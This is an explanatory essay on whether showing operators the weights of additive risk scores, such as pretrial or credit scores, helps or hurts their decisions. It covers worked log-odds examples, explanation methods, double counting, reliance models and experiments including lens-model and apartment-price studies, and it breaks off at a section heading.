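# Whether displaying the weights of automated risk scores improves or distorts human judgement

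## What a risk score is and what an operator can be shown

A risk score estimates the chance of an unwanted outcome. It is a number or category that a formula calculates from recorded facts about a person or case. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, banks to predict default, and hospitals to estimate the chance of a stroke. Child welfare agencies and fraud teams use them too. Usually a member of staff, here called the operator, considers the score alongside other information about the person and makes or prepares the decision. An organization that adopts a score must therefore also decide how much of the calculation to show the operator.

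Scores of this kind are about a century old. In 1928 Burgess gave parole candidates 0 to 21 points for their criminal history and demographics, and the total determined their estimated chance of "making good" (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *FasterRisk*). American courts now use the Public Safety Assessment, which assigns points to nine facts about a defendant (APPR, *How the PSA Works*), and COMPAS, a commercial tool. COMPAS's maker provides little documentation, but outside researchers reconstruct the tool as roughly additive, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

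### An additive score, worked through

An additive score multiplies each recorded fact by a fixed number and adds up the results. Each kind of fact is a factor (age, say), the value it takes in one case is an input ("age 22"), and the fixed number is the factor's weight, which is the same for everyone scored. The following score is invented:

log-odds of a missed court date = −2.0 + 0.8 (pending charge) + 1.2 (earlier missed date) + 0.5 (under 23)

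Each bracket takes the value 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. The odds are the chance of missing the date divided by the chance of appearing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Designers add on this scale because the sum can take any value and still convert to a risk between 0 and 100%. The conversion is the standard logistic formula, which Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) set out in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*:

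risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Someone with a pending charge and an earlier missed date has log-odds of −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 0, which is a risk of 50%. Someone whose only factor is being under 23 has log-odds of −1.5 and a risk of about 18%. Someone with none of the three factors has a risk of 12%.

A weight multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so its effect in percentage points depends on the person's other factors. An earlier missed date multiplies the odds by 3.3 (e to the power 1.2), which raises the risk from 12% to 31% for a person with no other factor, and from 33% to 62% for a person under 23 with a pending charge.

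Designers often round the weights into points so that staff can add them without a calculator. Rounding to the nearest whole number works badly here because 0.8 and 1.2 both become 1, and 0.5 could become 0 or 1. In an example from Liu and colleagues, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the factors drop out of the score. Designers usually avoid this by multiplying the weights before rounding them. Multiplying the three invented weights by 2.5 gives 2.0, 3.0 and 1.25, which round to 2 points for a pending charge, 3 for an earlier missed date and 1 for being under 23. Each point then stands for 0.4 on the log-odds scale.

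| Factors present | Log-odds | Risk | Points | Risk from points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 12% | 0 | 12% |
| Under 23 | −1.5 | 18% | 1 | 17% |
| Pending charge | −1.2 | 23% | 2 | 23% |
| Earlier missed date | −0.8 | 31% | 3 | 31% |
| Pending charge, under 23 | −0.7 | 33% | 3 | 31% |
| Earlier missed date, under 23 | −0.3 | 43% | 4 | 40% |
| Pending charge, earlier missed date | 0.0 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
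| All three | 0.5 | 62% | 6 | 60% |

The loss is small in this case, though two people with different risks now share a total of 3 points. It can be larger in others, and Ustun and Rudin (2016) warn in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that rounding and scaling can make the stated risks differ from the observed ones in ways that are hard to correct. The method of rounding also matters. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment rounded odds ratios, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The same procedure would give the invented score 2, 3 and 2 points, and youth would count as much as a pending charge. Some scores are not based on estimated weights. A panel of experts chose the points of CHADS₂, which doctors use to assess stroke risk: one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke.

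### What the screen can show

Suppose that the person scored is 30 years old, with a pending charge and an earlier missed date. An agency can show the operator progressively more:

| Level of display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Score alone | Risk of a missed court date: 50% |
| List of factors | The score uses pending charge, earlier missed date and age under 23 |
| Inputs | Pending charge: yes. Earlier missed date: yes. Under 23: no |
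| Contributions | Pending charge +0.8; earlier missed date +1.2; under 23: 0 |
| Weights | The whole formula, with the starting value of −2.0 |

An operator who sees only the 50% and knows about the earlier missed date cannot tell whether the score already reflects it. If it does, raising the estimate because of the missed date would be double counting, or adjusting for the same fact twice. A list of factors removes this doubt. It also lets the operator identify their private information, meaning relevant facts that they know and the score does not use, such as a hospital stay that explains the missed date. The list does not show how much each factor affects the score.

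An operator who sees the inputs can check them against the file. Under the heading of transparency, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) oblige agencies that use the Public Safety Assessment to print the person's result on every factor in the report. If the earlier missed date is a clerk's mistake, an operator who sees the inputs can spot it, and one who also has the weights can work out how it affected the score. Without the missed date, the log-odds fall from 0 to −1.2 and the risk from 50% to 23%. The weights also let the operator calculate the risk for other people, such as 62% for a 22-year-old with the same record.

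For Ustun and Rudin, a main attraction of additive scores is that users can gauge the effect of changing several inputs and "override predictions in an informed manner if needed". An override is a recorded decision that departs from the score's recommendation. Their argument is about what the format makes possible, and an operator may look at the weights without doing either.

### Weights and contributions

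A contribution is the amount by which one input raises or lowers one person's score against a stated reference case. The contributions in the table above take as their reference a person with none of the three factors. Many displays use the average person instead, which changes the contributions. Suppose that 40% of the people this court scores have a pending charge, 25% have an earlier missed date and 20% are under 23. The average log-odds are then −1.28. For the same 30-year-old, the pending charge now contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.48, the earlier missed date +0.90, and not being under 23 contributes −0.10. These add up to 1.28, which brings the total back to 0. Age had no effect in the first calculation and has a slightly favourable one in the second, although the person and the score are the same. If the screen doesn't state the reference case, the operator has to guess which calculation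 was used.

Anyone who has the weights of an additive score can calculate either set of contributions exactly, because the weights are the whole model. A complex model, such as a random forest (which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees), has no single weight for age, because the effect of age depends on the other inputs. Software has to estimate the contributions after the model has produced its prediction. SHAP, the best-known method, replaces some of a person's inputs with values from other people, records how the prediction changes, and averages over many such combinations. LIME varies the inputs at random and fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions near the person's own case. The common general-purpose version of SHAP also samples at random, so both methods can give slightly different numbers when someone runs them twice on the same person.

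*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures how much such numbers can shift. Patel trained a random forest on American census data to predict who earns over $50,000, then, without retraining it, replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands. He compared the contribution of age before and after for 120 people. The contribution calculated by SHAP changed by more than the method's own random variation in all six set-ups, while the one calculated by LIME, which has larger random variation, did so in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the ranking of the factors hardly changed. An operator who reads only the ranking would therefore notice little, but one who reads the figure for age could see a materially different number beside the same prediction. Banding also changes the forest's input, so Patel does not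 attribute the whole shift to the explanation method.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on one credit-scoring model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but did not reliably agree on the order. The contribution of income was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest. Pratama and Tseng treat this as a sign of instability, which seems hasty because contributions to the invented score also change sign when the reference is the average person: a pending charge adds 0.48 and the lack of one subtracts 0.32. Their description of a contribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it" does hold for complex models.

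*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point mathematically. It calls an explanation informative if the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that fits the prediction alone. SHAP recovers the weights of a linear formula. The paper proves that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, although it becomes informative if the reader also knows that the trees are shallow. The proof concerns what someone could deduce about the model, not whether an operator decides better or worse with the contributions on the screen.

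### Two ways to misread a weight

The weight of 1.2 means that, among people who are alike on the other two factors, those with an earlier missed date miss the next one more often. It does not establish that the earlier missed date causes the later one. The cause may be a lack of transport, or a court that sends its letters to old addresses. Janse and colleagues add that changing an input makes the person resemble a different group from the one used for the estimate, and that the change takes time, during which risk still builds up.

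A model of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people gave current smokers a lower risk than people who had never smoked. The paper warned against reading this as causal, but according to *Lost without a cause*, an article on causal thinking in health research, readers did so anyway, and this led to policies. Trained researchers can make this mistake too. The review *Prediction or causality* found that 46 of 180 studies from leading medical journals confused prediction with causation. In the prediction studies, the most common error was reading the factors' effects as causal.

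A weight also depends on which other factors are in the formula. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the software library scikit-learn, gives an example using American wage data from 1985. Wages in the data rise with age, but age receives a negative weight because the formula also includes years of experience, which tend to rise with age.

The same example shows why weights on different scales cannot be compared directly. The weight for not belonging to a union is −0.117 and applies to a yes-or-no fact, while the weight for age is −0.031 per year. With everything else held fixed, the 46 years between the youngest and oldest workers amount to −1.42, so age can make a larger difference than union membership even though the union weight is nearly four times as large. The invented score avoids this problem because all its factors are yes-or-no, but the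 problem would return if the designer replaced "under 23" with age in years.

### What better judgement could mean

Whether a display improves or distorts judgement depends on how judgement is measured. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but it can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a rule that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore also measure ranking and calibration. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a person who goes on to miss court has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, which leaves many errors for an operator to catch. Calibration means that stated risks match observed frequencies, so about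 half of the people with a score of 50% miss their court date. Both measures also apply to an operator's own estimates.

Catching the score's errors is a separate skill. Overreliance means following a score or recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means departing from one when it is right. A score of 18% means that about 18 in 100 such people will miss court, so one person missing court does not show that the score was wrong. To identify an error, researchers need either a yes-or-no recommendation to compare with the outcome or a definite fault such as a false input.

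They also need to know what the operator thought beforehand. If an operator already meant to release someone, and the recommendation to release proves mistaken, the final decision looks like overreliance even though the advice may have changed nothing. An agency that records only final decisions cannot tell whether this happened. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts overreliance only where a correct first decision was changed to match wrong advice, and infers nothing from cases where the first decision already matched the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked for a judgement before showing the advice.

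Consistency means that people with the same relevant facts get the same decision, whichever operator they meet. A formula always achieves this for the facts it uses. Overrides reduce consistency, which is beneficial if the operator has relevant information that the formula doesn't use, but harmful if the override comes from mood or fatigue.

Equal treatment of groups has several conflicting definitions. One requires that people labelled "high risk" go on to have the outcome equally often in every group. Another requires that the rates of false alarms and correct detections be the same in every group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a score cannot in general meet both requirements when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

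An operator can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Suppose a yes-or-no recommendation is right in 80 of 100 cases. An operator who always follows it gets 80 right, with perfect consistency, but catches none of its errors. A second operator, after seeing the weights, rejects 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 15 of the 80 right ones, and so catches half of the errors but gets only 75 cases right. Accuracy can also improve while equal treatment worsens. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessments predicted more accurately than those who did not, but the assessments also had a racially unequal effect on how participants judged high-risk defendants.

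## When knowing the weights should help, in theory

Formal models of decisions often begin with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each outcome follows each combination of facts and effortlessly updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose an operator who reasons this way receives a calibrated score of 50% and has no private information. The operator cannot tell which half of the people with that score will miss their court date, so 50% is the best estimate for each of them. Knowing the weights would not change this estimate, because the weights are the same for everyone.

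Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove more generally that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the score. Software computes the explanation from those two things, and by a theorem of Blackwell's, processing a signal never makes it more informative. An operator who sees only the score can still learn something from a display of contributions if the score has lost detail. In the points version of the invented score, for example, people with different risks share a total of 3, and their inputs distinguish them.

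An ideal reasoner cannot do worse by seeing the weights either, because they can ignore them. If a display makes predictions worse, the operator must be short of attention or making a mistake. Decisions can also change because the operator objects to a factor. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real loans of $10,000. When explanations revealed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Such an override may cost the lender money without being an error of reasoning.

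### Double counting in numbers

The proof assumes that the operator knows how the score, the inputs and the outcome vary together. Few operators know this, and operators with private information need to know which facts the score already includes. Physicians who plan how long surgery will take, for example, often have contextual knowledge that the AI lacks, according to *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*.

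The 30-year-old with a pending charge and an earlier missed court date has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50%. An operator who sees only the 50% reads in the file that this defendant has missed court before. If the operator assumes that the score omits this, and judges its importance correctly, they add 1.2 to the log-odds, which raises the estimate to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. The correct estimate is still 50%, because the score already included the missed date. Even an ideal reasoner would go wrong without the list of factors. If they thought it equally likely that the score did or did not include the missed date, they would average the two figures and settle on 63%.

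Suppose the operator knows that the defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court, a fact the score does not use. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is among people who miss court divided by how common it is among people who appear. If 20% of those who miss court have such an arrangement and 40% of those who appear do, the ratio is 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 (a 50% risk) become 0.5 (a 33% risk). An operator who wrongly assumes that the score already accounts for transport leaves the estimate at 50%.

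| What the operator knows | Does the score count it? | What the operator assumes | Operator's estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed date | Yes | Not counted | 77% | 50% |
| Earlier missed date | Yes | Counted | 50% | 50% |
| Lift to court | No | Counted | 50% | 33% |
| Lift to court | No | Not counted | 33% | 33% |

A list of factors is enough to prevent both mistakes. The weights become useful when private information changes the meaning of an input. If the defendant missed the earlier date because he was in hospital, that absence may not predict whether he will attend the next hearing, in which case the operator should leave it out. The list alone doesn't show whether to subtract 2 percentage points or 27, but the weights let the operator work out that the risk falls to 23%, as it would if a clerk had recorded the missed date by mistake.

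The step from 50% to 33% assumes that the ratio of 0.5 holds among people with the same inputs as this defendant. It does if the lift is unrelated to the inputs, both among people who miss court and among people who appear. Many other facts are related to the inputs. Suppose that half of those who miss court have an earlier missed date, compared with a fifth of those who appear, and that 20% of people with an earlier missed date have a stable address, compared with 70% of people without one, whether or not they go on to miss court. A stable address is then less common among those who miss court (45%) than among those who appear (60%), a ratio of 0.75. An operator who applies this ratio lowers the estimate from 50% to 43%. The correct estimate is still 50%, because among people with the same record, a stable address makes no difference to the chance of missing court. The operator could not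 see this from the list or the weights, because the score does not use the address.

### Displays that show only some factors

Screens often show only a few of many factors, and the selection itself carries information. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a sophisticated reader, who considers why the algorithm chose these facts and left out others, with a naive reader, who takes the displayed facts at face value and makes a best guess about the rest.

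A screen might show no score and list only the factors that apply, in this case an earlier missed date. A sophisticated reader concludes that the defendant has no pending charge and is not under 23, and estimates the risk at 31%. A naive reader treats both facts as unknown. If 40% of defendants have a pending charge and 20% are under 23, and the two are unrelated, the naive reader's estimate is 41%.

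Guo and Spiess prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. They also find that more information can make estimates worse. In a calculation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, ten facts chosen separately for each home led to better price estimates than all 43 facts other than the price. This is weak support for hiding weights from operators, because the algorithm that chose the facts had each home's full record, including the price, and could pick facts that would bring estimates closer to it, while a risk score is calculated without access to the outcome.

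### Limited attention

Explanations that add no information can still help people who cannot use all the information they have. According to Guo and colleagues, such an explanation may make the relevant information easier to extract, or it may let people check a prediction against their own understanding of the facts. Someone who has no idea how the facts relate to the outcome cannot make this check, and can benefit only if the explanation directly conveys something about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

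Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, model the decision of an operator for whom thinking is costly:

1. The operator must make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a defendant will miss court, and starts with a prior belief μ that the answer is yes.
2. A machine predicts yes or no. With probability θ it is a good machine and always right. Otherwise its prediction is no better than a coin toss, and the operator does not know which kind it is.
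3. An explanation gives a hint about whether the machine is good. The hint is correct with probability ξ, which runs from 1/2 (no information) to 1 (certainty).
4. The operator updates their belief on the prediction and the hint, then chooses how closely to examine the case. Each unit of information gained this way costs λ, which is high when the operator is pressed for time.

The operator examines the case only if their belief lies between 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1) and e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1). For λ = 1, these thresholds are 27% and 73%. Outside this range, examining the case would take more effort than it is worth, so the operator acts on their existing belief. An operator who examines the case is right with a probability equal to the upper threshold, here 73%, but needs more effort to reach that accuracy if they start out less certain.

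With a prior of 50%, a 40% chance that the machine is good and λ = 1, the formulas give these results as shares of all cases:

| Reliability of the hint (ξ) | Correct decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance | Effort compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no explanation) | 73% | 25% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 0.55 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 84% | 8% | 8% | 2.3 |

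Without an explanation, a prediction of "yes" raises the operator's belief from 50% to 70%. A hint of reliability 0.55 moves it to 72% if favourable or 68% if unfavourable. Both are below the threshold for accepting the prediction without further thought, so the operator still examines every case and saves only a little effort. A favourable hint of reliability 0.8 raises the belief to 86%, which is enough for the operator to accept the prediction without further thought. An unfavourable one lowers it to 57%, so the operator examines the case much more closely and rejects more predictions, including some correct ones.

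These patterns hold generally in the model. Weak explanations leave accuracy unchanged, while stronger ones raise it by reducing overreliance more than they increase underreliance. Overreliance never falls below underreliance, and the effects are larger when λ is higher. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, strong explanations can also add to the operator's mental load when time is short, the task is complex and the operator doubts the machine. *Human and machine* (Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2020) had already found, using a model without explanations, that machine advice can increase the effort of people under time pressure.

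This applies to weights only if they give a hint about the score's quality. The model assumes that a hint is right at least half the time and that the operator knows how reliable it is. Weights do not vary from case to case, so the operator can only learn from them about the score as a whole. An absurd weight may be a good reason to distrust a score. But if poor scores have plausible weights as often as good ones do, then ξ is 1/2 and displaying the weights should change nothing. An operator who still found plausible weights reassuring would rely on the score too much, a mistake that the model excludes.

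### Whether checking is worth the effort

Boyacı and colleagues do not count the effort of reading the explanation itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) focuses on this effort. In its account, people choose between accepting the AI's answer, checking it, perhaps with the help of an explanation, and solving the task alone by weighing the effort and reward of each. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking considerably easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

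Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Online participants had to identify the real exit among four, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50. The researchers had expected an effect in the 25 × 25 mazes too.

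In the other studies, explanations that were easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of written directions ("left, up, right"), reduced overreliance more. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of hard mazes.

A path through a maze is unusually good evidence because a single crossed wall proves the answer wrong, whereas the weights of a risk score offer no such proof. If an operator finds no wrong inputs and nothing relevant left out, the weights give little further help in deciding whether to accept the score, and reading them still takes time.

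In a second experiment, Chan also found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They did not think through how each possible explanation would change their decisions. In the loan experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for predictions but avoided explanations, which Chan interprets as wilful ignorance of the model's treatment of women and minorities. If an agency puts the weights behind an optional link, few operators may therefore open it, even where the weights would help them.

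### Separating two kinds of loss

If operators with a display make worse decisions than an ideal reasoner would, they may be following the recommendation too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure these losses separately. They define the reliance level as the share of cases in which the operator adopts the recommendation, counting only cases where the operator's own judgement differs from it.

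Suppose a person and a recommendation disagree about a yes-or-no outcome in 100 cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The recommendation is right 90% of the time in 50 of the cases and 30% of the time in the other 50, and the visible facts show which group a case belongs to. Someone who always follows the recommendation gets 60 right, which is the baseline. An ideal reasoner follows it only in the first 50 cases and gets 80 right, which is the benchmark.

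Suppose a real operator follows the recommendation in 45 of the first 50 cases and 25 of the others, and gets 66 right on average. An operator who follows it 70 times can average at most 72 right, by following it in all of the first 50 cases and 20 of the rest. The benchmark is 20 correct decisions above the baseline. The real operator loses 8 of those 20 by relying on the recommendation too often, which Guo and colleagues would report as a reliance loss of 40%, and 6 by relying on it in the wrong cases, which they would report as a discrimination loss of 30%.

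The two losses need different remedies. Telling operators how often the score is right could correct their overall level of reliance. Showing the weights is more likely to help with discrimination, because operators can see which cases involve something the score leaves out. This difference is obscured if every wrong recommendation that someone follows is counted as overreliance. By that count, even the ideal reasoner in the example overrelies in 5 cases and underrelies in 15.

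Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply a similar benchmark to explanations, using data from two earlier studies. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words with the largest weights in the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than knowing the weights. In the other study, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point. Those explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what participants were already using.

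Researchers can also mistake missing information for bias. Jessica Hullman argues in a blog post that they can call decisions flawed only if participants had enough information for a rational person to find the best answer. She and a colleague found that only 6 of 35 studies that claimed to show bias met this condition. She also distinguishes between failing to extract information from a display and failing to combine it correctly with prior beliefs. Misunderstanding the reference case of a contribution would be a failure of the first kind, and double counting would be a failure of the second.

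### Reading weights as causes

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, propose a way explanations could do harm. People infer a causal story from a model's predictions, for example that longer job tenure reduces the risk of loan default, but they also have causal beliefs of their own. An explanation highlights a few factors, which makes any conflict between the story and those beliefs more noticeable. People then focus on the conflicting factor, give it too much causal importance and neglect other relevant facts.

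Wan and colleagues studied a model that predicts which job seekers will remain unemployed for a year or more. When they approximated its predictions with a simple formula, a college education had a positive weight, meaning that it raised the predicted risk of long-term unemployment. A counsellor who believes that degrees help people find work would probably find this odd. In the study's field experiment with 156 counsellors, counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a factor that conflicted with their beliefs. The result fits the theory, but the experiment randomised only six job centres, which may have differed considerably by chance.

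Causal thinking can be useful. An operator who disregards a missed court date because the defendant was in hospital is reasoning about why it was missed, which is a sensible use of private information. Operators make a mistake when they reject a weight because it would be wrong as a causal claim.

A conflict between the model's logic and a person's own can also be useful. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations gave people a more accurate view of their own ability, mainly when they revealed such a conflict. Participants became less overconfident and delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. They were deciding whether to hand over a task, whereas the job counsellors were deciding whether to change an assessment, so the same kind of conflict might help with the first decision but distract from the second.

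Mistaken beliefs about factors may also fade with practice. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that repeatedly chooses which factors to show to someone with wrong beliefs about their importance. Showing factors that the person already uses well gives better decisions at first, even if other factors are more informative, but it keeps the person from learning about those other factors. The best choice depends on how much the designer values later decisions and how efficiently the person learns.

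### Predictions for the experiments

Applied to a display of weights, the accounts predict different results:

| Account | Expected effect of displaying the weights | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | No change in accuracy if the operator has the same facts as the score and no others | A reliable gain or loss |
| Double counting | Fewer adjustments for facts already in the score, with most of the gain available from a list of factors | Operators adjust for those facts as often as before |
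| Limited attention | Less overreliance and more underreliance if the weights are a good guide to the score's quality; more effort for doubtful operators under time pressure | A good guide to quality increases overreliance |
| Costs and benefits | Less overreliance where the display makes an error quick to find | The same effect on obvious and hidden errors |
| Causal reading | Worse decisions where a displayed factor contradicts the operator's beliefs | The same effect whatever the operator believes |
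| Learning | Possible losses at first, then gains with practice and feedback | No improvement over many cases |

The benefit with the strongest theoretical support is that seeing the weights helps operators correctly add information that they have and the model lacks. An experiment cannot detect this benefit if it gives participants only the facts the model uses, though it can still show whether the display distracts them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used apartment-price experiments to test another hypothesis, that people would follow a clear model with few factors more closely than an opaque model with many. Following a model more closely improves decisions only if the model is right more often than the person when they would otherwise have disagreed.

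## Experiments that show people the weights

Long before software displayed weights beside a computed score, psychologists taught people the weights and had them make predictions without seeing a score. Participants in these studies estimate an outcome from several factors, called cues. Some get only outcome feedback, which is the true answer after each prediction. Others get cognitive feedback, which describes how the cues relate to the outcome, how the participant has been using them, or both.

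### The lens model equation

Researchers usually analyse such predictions with the lens model, which fits two additive formulas to the same cases. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* gives its regression form, which amounts to this:

actual outcome = sum of (best-fitting weight × cue) + remainder

person's prediction = sum of (person's own weight × cue) + remainder

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* illustrates the model with physicians who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. One formula relates features of the slides to the number of months the patients lived, and the other relates the same features to the physicians' judgements. The lens model equation then splits a person's achievement, r_a, which is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, into four components:

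r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the first formula predicts the outcome. R_s measures how consistently the person applies their own weights from case to case. G is the correlation between the two formulas' values, and it equals 1 if the person gives the cues the right relative weights. C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive when the person's departures from their own formula reflect something about the outcome that the weighted cues miss, most obviously because the person has private information.

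Suppose that the best formula has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome:

| Who predicts | G | R_s | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with poor weights, applied unevenly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Someone with the right weights, applied unevenly | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| The same person with some private information | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Someone who departs from the right weights only a little, with equally informative departures | 1 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
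| The formula itself | 1 | 1 | – | 0.60 |

Learning the weights helps the first person, but most of the gap between them and the formula remains because they still apply the weights inconsistently. Private information lets a person beat the formula only if they depart from it sparingly. The person in the third row has such information but still does worse than the formula, because their departures are only slightly informative and add a lot of noise.

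### What people gained from learning the weights

In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information describes how the participant uses the cues, and functional validity information describes how well the two match. They concluded that task information appeared to be the part that improved performance.

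In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this conclusion with 133 undergraduates, who predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback or none, and did the task again. All the groups that received task information predicted better than the group without feedback. Cognitive information alone did not improve predictions, and adding cognitive and functional validity information to task information brought no further gain. The students could not tell what had helped them, as their ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between the groups.

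In a second experiment, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) repeated the task with 323 undergraduates (*Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*). Task information was again necessary for improvement. It made little difference whether the students saw the feedback as numbers and text or as graphs, or whether the researchers elaborated on it.

People gain most from such teaching when they cannot guess the weights for themselves. Adelman (1981) varied how much a task's subject matter revealed about the true relation between cues and outcome. When it revealed nothing, participants who were told the rule (cognitive feedback) did better than those who were shown the right answers (outcome feedback), even though the cues could predict the outcome perfectly.

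An agency that publishes a risk score's weights gives its operators task information, while one that sends them statistics about their own past decisions gives them cognitive information. The baseball results favour task information. But the students had no formula to consult while they predicted, whereas an operator with a risk score already has the weighted sum, calculated without arithmetic errors. The score may therefore already give the operator the help that the weights gave the students.

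### Apartment prices with visible or hidden weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (final version 2021) tests what happens when people have both the prediction and the weights. Across four online experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They preregistered their main hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data.

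Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Everyone except a comparison group also saw the prediction of an additive formula. The formula used only bathrooms and floor area for some participants and all eight facts for others. Half of each of these two groups saw the formula's weights. The two-factor formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

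Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated the effect of the display from the effect of a better or worse formula. They gave the eight-factor formula the same starting value and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area as the two-factor one, and estimated only the other six weights. Each formula explained 82% of the variation in prices. They then chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Participants in different groups therefore had the same facts and the same advice, and only the presentation of the formula varied.

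The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, began with ten practice apartments, after each of which participants learned the actual price. In the test that followed, they looked at an apartment and the formula, guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the ten ordinary test apartments were as follows:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the formula's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the formula's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the actual price |
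|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two factors, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight factors, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight factors, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No formula | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two weights made the formula's prediction much easier to guess, but participants who saw eight weights guessed it less accurately than those who saw none. People who have to add up eight products in their heads may do worse than people who rely on a general impression of the formula's earlier predictions.

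Understanding the formula did not lead people to follow it. The researchers had expected participants who saw the two weights to stay closer to its predictions than those who saw the eight-factor formula with its weights hidden, but found no significant difference. This comparison changes both the number of factors and the visibility of the weights, but the table shows that results varied little with either. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a gap of $50,000, about 4% of the $1.2 million average price, but the study could have missed a smaller effect.

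Access to a prediction reduced the average error by $83,000 to $99,000, whereas the four presentations of the formula differed from one another by at most $16,000. Participants would have done better still on the ordinary apartments if they had adopted the formula's prediction.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

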